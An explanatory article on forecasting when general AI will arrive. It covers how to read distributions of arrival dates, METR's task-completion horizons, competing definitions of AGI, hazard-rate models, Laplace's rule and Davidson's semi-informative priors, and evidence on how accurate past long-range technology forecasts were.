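# Time horizons in technology forecasting and the disagreement over when general AI will arrive

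## What a timeline forecast states, and the two meanings of "time horizon"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or another defined milestone. Some forecasters survey experts, others extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do, and many simply weigh the arguments and name a year.

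Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are far apart. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert answered 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That November the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, forecast that AI able to replace the human researchers at a leading AI company would arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). To judge which forecast is right, it helps to know what each year refers to.

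### A distribution over years

A forecast given as a single year summarizes a set of probabilities, one for each year in which the milestone might arrive. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2027 spreads 100 percentage points over the future as follows.

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Probability per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
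| 2030–2034 | 30% | 6% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 20% | 2% | 70% |
| 2045–2064 | 20% | 1% | 90% |
| 2065–2104 | 10% | 0.25% | 100% |

The running total, plotted against the years, is the cumulative curve. It gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by a given date, so it never falls. The 10% point is the date when the total reaches 10%, which is the end of 2028. The 50% point is the end of 2034, and the 90% point is the end of 2064.

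From the same forecast, the forecaster could truthfully give a journalist any of three dates, which span fourteen years. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2029. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2034. The mean is the sum of each row's midpoint multiplied by its probability. Counted in years from the start of 2027, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 58 = 16, or the start of 2043.

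The mode, median and mean dates differ because the distribution has a long right tail. A milestone not yet reached cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive a very long time from now. The mean is the most sensitive to that tail. Moving the latest 10% of the probability a century later moves the mean ten years later but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If that 10% represents "never", the distribution has no mean, which is a good reason to report medians.

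Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes an August forecast by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for the full automation of coding, with 10%, 50% and 90% dates of June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The 10% date is about two and a half years before the 50% date, while the 90% date is more than forty years after it.

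A scenario that places the milestone in the most likely year therefore describes a fast future. The invented forecaster gives only a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, so they think there is an 80% chance that the milestone will arrive later than in a 2029 scenario.

This caused confusion over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed narrative published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title as the authors' central estimate. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. At the launch, Scott Alexander had already suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace had been close to the lead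 author's median when the writing began, but that the median had moved later by publication.

When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, reported that its forecast had moved later. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that they had compared the mode of the old forecast with a different kind of figure, the new model's output with every input at its median value. That output can itself differ from the median forecast, which is the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. In a right-skewed distribution the median is later than the mode, so comparing an old mode with a new median shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

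Forecasts also carry conditions, which people often omit when they repeat the forecasts. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median date is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The panel's conditional 75% point was 2065, so the unconditional median would fall somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but removing the assumption clearly makes the date later. The AI Futures Project's dates are also earlier than they would be without its condition, which is different. Since August 2026, it has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

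### The other "time horizon"

In forecasting, a horizon is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2026 about 2050 has a horizon of 24 years.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses "time horizon" for something unrelated: a measure of what a model can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

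P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is half an hour. Anyone who quotes a METR figure without the success rate has left out a factor of four in this example.

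The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A horizon measured on one kind of work also does not apply to others. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

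The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its task suite had too few hard tasks left. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

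A single forecast can involve both kinds of time horizon. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Those hours measure the length of the tasks, while the forecast covered a period of a little under twelve months. By early March a new model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, so her January forecast looked far too low within two months.

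From here on, METR's measure is the *task-completion horizon*, and *forecast horizon* means the distance from a forecast to its date.

### What the milestones require

A forecast date means little unless the event is specified, and "AGI" can refer to several different events. Many AGI forecasts use one of five definitions.

Two definitions come from a long-running survey of authors at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. The instructions also include "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives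 "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each one "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can.

LEAP's eighth survey wave, the source of the 2050 figure, defined AGI as a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" and costs "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" to run. The system must outperform that employee on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged by 2025 performance. The survey asked panellists when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, which may happen later than the system's arrival.

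The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower steps. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". Lifland and colleagues describe a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI so good that a company "would rather fire all their human researchers" and leave the work to AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more technically as an Automated Coder that also matches the "research taste" of a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's top researcher. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions and picking and interpreting experiments.

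| Milestone | Physical work included? | Cost limit | Deployment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, every task | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| FAOL | Yes, every occupation | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| AGI (LEAP Wave 8) | No | Up to five times human labour | It must be on sale, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Automated Coder | No | 5% of the company's computing power | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | 1% of the company's computing power, besides the coding allowance | No |

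None of the five requires that anyone lose a job. A forecast of mass unemployment, or of an economy run by machines, would need further assumptions about how quickly firms buy the technology and reorganise around it.

Because the LEAP and HLMI definitions use the word "every", a single occupation that AI cannot yet perform is enough to delay the LEAP milestone, and a single physical task is enough to delay HLMI. The Superhuman AI Researcher concerns only one profession at one kind of company. Someone could therefore forecast the researcher for 2027 and the panel's AGI for 2050 without contradiction. The AI Futures Project does not hold that combination of views, and it also puts the probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

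### Where the probabilities come from, and how to score them

Forecasters use two broad approaches. The outside view starts from how often similar things have happened before. To predict when a new railway will open, a forecaster can look up how late the last fifty railways were. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself, such as the railway's route, its contractor and how much track is already down. For AI, a forecaster taking the outside view might check how past predictions of human-level AI turned out, while one taking the inside view might track computing power, benchmark scores and the remaining obstacles.

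Most serious forecasts mix the two. In December 2025, Lifland's detailed model put the arrival of the Automated Coder in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because models like his tend to contain undiscovered mistakes and because an earlier correction of the same kind now looked right to him. This correction is based on experience with models in general rather than on anything specific to AI.

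The outside view is hard to apply because forecasters must choose which past cases count as similar. AGI might belong with past AI predictions, with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, or with steady trends that continued. Each class gives a different base rate, and choosing among them requires the same judgement about details that the outside view is meant to avoid.

One test of a forecaster's probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster rates at 70%, about 70% occur. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

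A scoring rule also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The invented forecaster gave 20% to arrival by the end of 2029. If the milestone has not arrived by then, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If it has, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A rival who said 60% would score 0.36 if it has not arrived and 0.16 if it has.

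The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If someone believes *q* and states *p*, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. For someone who believes 20%, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 5% gives 0.1825. The unsquared distance from the outcome is not a proper score, because the same person would do best under it by stating 0%. Forecasters with a real but modest worry would then have a reason to hide it.

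A timeline can be scored this way one year at a time, since "by the end of 2029" and "by the end of 2030" are both yes-or-no questions. But these are hardly separate tests, because a single arrival date determines all the answers, and AGI, on any one definition, will arrive at most once. Evidence that someone is calibrated about distant dates has to come from other questions that have already resolved.

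## How probability builds up over a longer horizon

A forecaster's probabilities that general AI will arrive within five years and within fifty years are two points on the same cumulative curve. The difference between them is the probability that it will arrive after the first five years but within fifty. Some survey respondents, however, give answers that fit no single curve. For the rest, basic probability theory shows what those respondents are assuming.

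### Constant, rising and falling hazard

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard for AGI is a constant *h* per year. Cut the next *t* years into *k* short intervals. The chance of getting through one of them without AGI is 1 − ht/k, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/k)^k, which approaches e^(−ht) as the intervals shrink. The chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is therefore

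P(t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

A hypothetical forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI within 5 years. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, then e^(−5h) = 0.9, so *h* is about 0.021, or 2.1% a year. The chance within 10 years is then 19% rather than 20%, because the second five years matter only if AGI has not arrived in the first five. The chance reaches 41% at 25 years, 50% at about 33 years and 90% at about 109 years.

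Anyone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, but puts the 50% and 90% points earlier than a constant hazard would, is assuming that the hazard rises and should explain why. Suppose those points are 15 and 30 years away. Between years 5 and 15, the chance of still having no AGI drops from 0.9 to 0.5, which takes an average hazard of ln(0.9/0.5)/10, or 5.9% a year. Between years 15 and 30, the average has to be 10.7% a year, about five times the starting rate of 2.1%.

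The chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already (the hazard) may rise over time. One reason is that money, researchers and computing power may be growing, so that each year brings more attempts than the last. Another is that several separate things may be missing, so AGI can arrive early only if all of them do. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson supposed that AGI needed three independent capabilities, all missing in 2020, each with a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The chance of having all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, by 2036 and 22% by 2120. The average hazard after 2036 is nearly six times the average before it, although no single capability has become easier to achieve.

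A hazard can also rise and then fall. The dates in Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the full automation of coding imply an average hazard of roughly 13% a year until mid-2027, 23% a year from then until the start of 2030, and 4% a year over the following four decades. This pattern fits the view that current methods will probably fully automate coding soon, and that if they don't, something about the problem is much harder than it looks.

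Each year without AGI is evidence that the problem is hard, which lowers the estimated hazard even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the hazard is constant but gives even odds to 10% and 1% a year, for an average of 5.5%. The chance of going twenty years without AGI is only 14% at the higher rate, compared with 82% at the lower one. After such a wait, the forecaster should put about 14% on the higher rate, which brings the average hazard down to 2.3%. Uncertainty about difficulty therefore gives the forecast a long right tail, with more probability on late dates than a constant 5.5% hazard would imply.

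### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the extreme case, in which the forecaster has no idea what the rate is. He asked how likely it was that the sun would rise tomorrow, given only that it had risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for something that has not happened in any year so far.

Let *p* be the unknown chance of success in each trial, and treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

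∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, given that *n* already have: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is what remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

Most accounts date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 years without AGI by 2026 (*n* = 70). The chance of AGI within 10 years is then 10/81, or 12%. Within 30 years it is 30/101, or 30%. It reaches 50% when *m*, the number of years ahead, equals *n* + 1, which is 71 years, in 2097.

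A constant hazard with the same 12% chance in the first decade would reach 50% after 53 years and 90% after 175. Laplace's rule takes 639 years to reach 90%, because each failed year is further evidence that the task is hard. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, there will have been 80 failures and the median will be 81 years away, in 2117, which is 20 years later than the current median. The rule still implies that AGI will eventually arrive, since the chance of success approaches 1 as *m* grows.

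The weak point is the assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely. Davidson pointed out that this assumption, applied at Dartmouth, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Those odds are far too high for the start of an ambitious research project. A forecaster who starts with far too high an estimate will still have one that is too high after updating on the failures, unless there have been enough failures to outweigh the initial estimate.

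The rule's estimate also depends on how the forecaster divides time into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagined two seismologists who had watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten failed years and gets 10/21, or 48%, for the same period. They have the same evidence but started from different beliefs without noticing, because assuming that all values of *p* are equally likely for a decade is not equivalent to assuming it for a year.

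Their repair is to treat time as continuous. They model events as arriving at a constant unknown rate, and in the case where none has yet occurred they let the trials shrink towards zero length. After *T* years without an event, the chance of one in the next *t* years is

t / (T + t)

For AI, the repair barely changes the ten-year figure, from 12.3% to 12.5%, because 70 years is already a long record. It also doesn't remove the excessive optimism at the start. Sevilla and Erdil warned that their formula does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record so far is short. Whether 70 years counts as short depends on how hard AGI should have looked in 1956.

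### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula without mentioning trials. He argued in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) that observers should not assume they occupy a special position in time. If someone observes a thing at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of its lifetime has already passed. Its future is 39 times as long as its past at the 2.5% point and 1/39 as long at the 97.5% point, so with 95% confidence, it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age.

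Gott applied this to the human species and got a total lifespan of between 0.2 million and 8 million years. Applied to the 70-year wait for AGI, it gives a remaining wait of between 1.8 and 2,730 years, with a median of 70. The chance that the wait ends within *t* more years is *t*/(*T* + *t*), the same as in the continuous version of Laplace's rule. The interval runs from 2028 to the fifth millennium, which reflects how little information the argument uses but is too wide to settle many disputes.

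The method works on some things. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the human spaceflight program*, says it can be used when the moment of observation is not special. He checked the 95% rule against the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his original paper appeared. Assuming none would serve past the age of 100, the rule had held for 94.55% of them, with one case still open. The leaders were at all stages of their time in office on that date, so the condition was close to true.

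Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, granted Gott's proposal "a grain of truth" but denied that it has the universal predictive power Gott claimed, because people usually know more about a thing than its age. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. Gott's method would put its median remaining life at one more month, but people know that most buildings last much longer.

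The wait for AGI also differs from the leaders in that people do not ask about it at random moments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used this to argue for early dates. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever ask will do so within the last doubling. A randomly chosen asker should therefore expect a median wait of one doubling time, which may be a few years. Assuming a random moment instead gives a median of 70 years. Gott's principle gives no basis for choosing between these assumptions, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

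### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but changed the starting point. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

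He called the answer a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is what someone should believe before considering further evidence. This one is semi-informative because it uses general knowledge about research projects but nothing specific to AI's methods and achievements.

The forecaster first has to choose a first-trial probability, 1/*N*: the chance that the very first trial would have succeeded. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

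1 / (N + n/v)

where *v* sets how stubbornly the forecaster holds to the first estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson mostly kept *v* at 1, and the chance of success within the next *m* trials is then m/(N + n + m − 1). His central value for *N* was 300, which has the same effect as adding 298 failed years to Laplace's count. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years to go until 2036, Laplace's rule gives 20% and Davidson's version gives 4.2%.

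In this setup, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that someone whose probability of AGI by 2036 is well under 5% must have got there mostly by believing that AGI looked centuries away before anyone had tried to build it. This counts against the common argument that AGI cannot be near because people have tried for decades and failed.

So where does 1/300 come from? Davidson looked for comparable cases:

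- Research fields have a good record with ambitious goals. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, though he had picked them from successful fields. He took 1/50 as an optimistic reading and 1/300 as a conservative one.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than one every twenty years to succeed. That suggested a ceiling of 1/100.
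- Only about two past technologies have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested a ceiling of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures had been falling at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.

He called all of these arguments fairly weak and chose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Moving from the low end of that range to the high end is enough alone to raise the probability for 2036 from 1.5% to 9%.

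The start date matters less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives a 12% probability of general AI by 2036. Counting from 1956 gives 8.9%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.22%, but this assumes that success was as likely in a Bronze Age year as in a twentieth-century one. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the 5000 BC start gave 5%.

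#### What counts as a trial

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that the rule treats years as independent attempts, whereas technology presumably improves and makes AGI more likely over time. One way to address the objection is to count effort instead of years. Davidson tried this with two definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have ever done, and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

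Counting by growth in research effort instead of by calendar year raises the estimate. Total research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson treated as normal, and he used 11% for AI. At 11%, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a normal year, so the 64 failed years count as about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance by 2036 is then roughly 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the calendar-year figure. The failed years are multiplied as well as the remaining ones, but they were a small part of the denominator, so the probability still rises.

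Computing power grew even faster, and Davidson expected more growth by 2036. He calculated these probabilities of AGI by 2036, all assuming it had not arrived by 2020.

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

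The central computing figure is high partly because Davidson gave half the weight to versions with a late start. It also rests partly on comparisons with the computation in human brains and in evolution, an approach that belongs with the compute-based models. Even so, the central column nearly quadruples from top to bottom, although the rows use the same facts about how close AI is to AGI and differ only in which measure of effort the forecaster treats as producing it.

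In his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three kinds of trial a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability. This produced an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) has the probability reaching 10% in about 2044 and 50% after 2100.

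An 8% chance over sixteen years would grow to 34% by 2100 if the hazard were constant. Davidson's estimate of 20% implies that the hazard falls sharply. He assumed that growth in research would slow after 2036 and that spending on computing power would level off, so later years would bring fewer trials. Continued failure would also be evidence that AGI is very hard or impossible.

#### The evidence it leaves out

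The obvious objection is that the forecast takes the view of someone isolated since 1956, so it ignores what people can see AI systems do. Many would call that the best evidence available. Davidson listed this among the weaknesses himself. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI systems of the day were plainly not close to AGI.

He replied that the prior is a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. As a simple adjustment, he suggested that anyone confident that AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count the years until then as failures in advance. That lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

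Counting failed years can only make the forecast later. It leaves out visible progress, such as the growth in METR's task-completion horizons, on which much of the argument for early dates rested by 2026. To include that evidence, a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely the observed progress would be if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. If it would be five times as likely, multiplying the odds by five raises the 4.6% probability to 19% and the 12% from Laplace's rule to 41%. Two people can therefore agree about what recent progress means and still reach very different forecasts because they started with different probabilities.

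Others reject the whole framework. One reader of the explainer's LessWrong version called the prior "useless", arguing that research has no clear first trial and that no such trial could determine the chances of all the later ones. Davidson defends the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI will take. He argued that other reasonable spreads, with the same initial view of the difficulty, would change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He tested this with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

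That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Being confident that three hard steps are left, or only one, can change the answer much more. But judging how many are left requires assessing the state of AI, which Davidson had set out to avoid.

### Questions that stop at a fixed year

Laplace's rule assumes that the event happens eventually. Some survey questions assume more, like the LEAP question whose median of 2050 was conditional on arrival before 2100. To recover a forecaster's actual probability for an earlier year from such an answer, multiply by the chance of arrival before the cut-off year *H*:

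P(by year t) = P(before H) × P(by year t, given arrival before H)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival date of 2050, a 75% point of 2070 and a 90% point of 2085. The forecaster's unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and by 2070 it is 45%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.6, or 83%, which is around 2078. A headline that gave this forecaster's median as 2050 would be about 28 years too early. If the chance of arrival before 2100 were 45%, there would be no unconditional median this century.

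Cutting off the distribution this way also makes the date depend on when the period covered by the question ends. The forecaster from the start of this section, who assumes a constant hazard of 2.1% a year, would answer as follows.

| Question covers the next | Chance of arrival in that time | Median, given arrival in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 41% | 11 years away |
| 75 years | 79% | 24 years away |
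| 200 years | 99% | 32 years away |
| No limit | 100% | 33 years away |

The same beliefs produce medians from 11 to 33 years away, depending on the question. When the question covers a short period, the conditional median depends mostly on the length of that period. With a low constant hazard, arrival is almost equally likely in every year of the period, so the median lands near the middle. A sceptic with a tenth of this forecaster's hazard would give AGI only a 5% chance of arriving within 25 years. If asked to assume that it does, the sceptic would give a median of about 12 years from now, one year later than the forecaster who thinks the chance is 41%.

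## How accurate past technology forecasts were at different horizons

Someone's probabilities can all fit one curve and still be very inaccurate. The only direct check is to wait for the forecast dates to pass, which can take decades, so researchers have instead checked forecasts made by earlier generations. The hit rates they report for long-range technology forecasts range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

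### Two sets of forecasts, two very different marks

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate all 100.

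According to Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the record of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, eight judges with scientific backgrounds independently graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule was strict, because a forecast with seven grades of 2 and one 3 would average 2.125 and fail. About 45% of the forecasts passed.

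The judges gave their highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggested that steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might have made computing easier to predict.

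Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item, some responsible expert would call success by 2000 very likely, and that they would "probably agree" in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to happen. He considered a milder reading but thought a second list in the book ruled it out. That list gave 25 "less likely" possibilities even odds, give or take a factor of five, or chances of 17% to 83%, so the 100 likelier items should all have been above 83%. Giving each of them a 90% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

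Military forecasts scored far better in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields, giving 1 for true, 0 for false and fractions for partly true. A statement counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, a prototype had passed its final tests, the system was on sale, or someone was using it, even experimentally.

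The average mark was 0.76. If a mark of 0.5 or more counts as correct, 81% of the statements were correct. In 2025, Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* As in Albright's results, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles.

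Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass than it may sound, because a system only had to exist by 2020. They had also discarded statements too vague to score. Armies pay for the weapons they expect to need, which helps military forecasts come true. Kott and Perconti also did not count the important technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of the five sources had predicted, a gap they call profound.

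They also cite a smaller study with a similar result. It covered 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981, half of which said that something would *not* happen. Thirty years later, 13 (72%) were right. With so few forecasts, this is weak evidence of skill, since coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

### Hit rates at short and long range

Neither of these sets has short-range forecasts to compare with the long-range ones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) covered both. It tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, and only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect.

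Each forecast named a year and counted as a success if it was early or late by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did.

The rule explains part of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a new kind of missile for 2020 and it appeared in 2010. Fye and colleagues would allow 7.5 years either way and count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. A research manager may only want to know whether something will exist by 2020, but an AI timeline is a claim about when something will arrive, which is closer to what Fye's rule tests.

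Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up that looked only at forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, started with 17 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen, such as *The Limits to Growth* and NASA's *Outlook for Space*. One contained no forecasts of its own. The other 16 yielded 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of 435, and removed 12 of these with extreme errors before running the statistical tests.

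Using the same 30% rule, Mullins found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. But the rule allows more error as the horizon grows, reaching nine years for a forecast thirty years ahead. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming the event could fall in any of 59 years. That figure is an average over horizons from 1 to 36 years. For forecasts that name a single year, a random guess is more likely to succeed at longer horizons.

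| Horizon | Forecasts | Hit rate | Hit rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 12–22% |
| Over 20 years | 252 | 37% | 22–36% |

At ten years, the forecasters did nearly three times as well as chance. Beyond twenty years, they ranged from clearly to barely better than chance, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. So accuracy may have fallen at longer horizons even though the hit rate stayed flat, and the flat rate does not mean that a thirty-year forecast gets as close to the right year as a ten-year one.

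The results by method are also less informative than they look. Extrapolations of numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for forecasts that came from asking experts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low success rate may reflect an unusually poor report or unusually hard questions rather than a weakness in the method.

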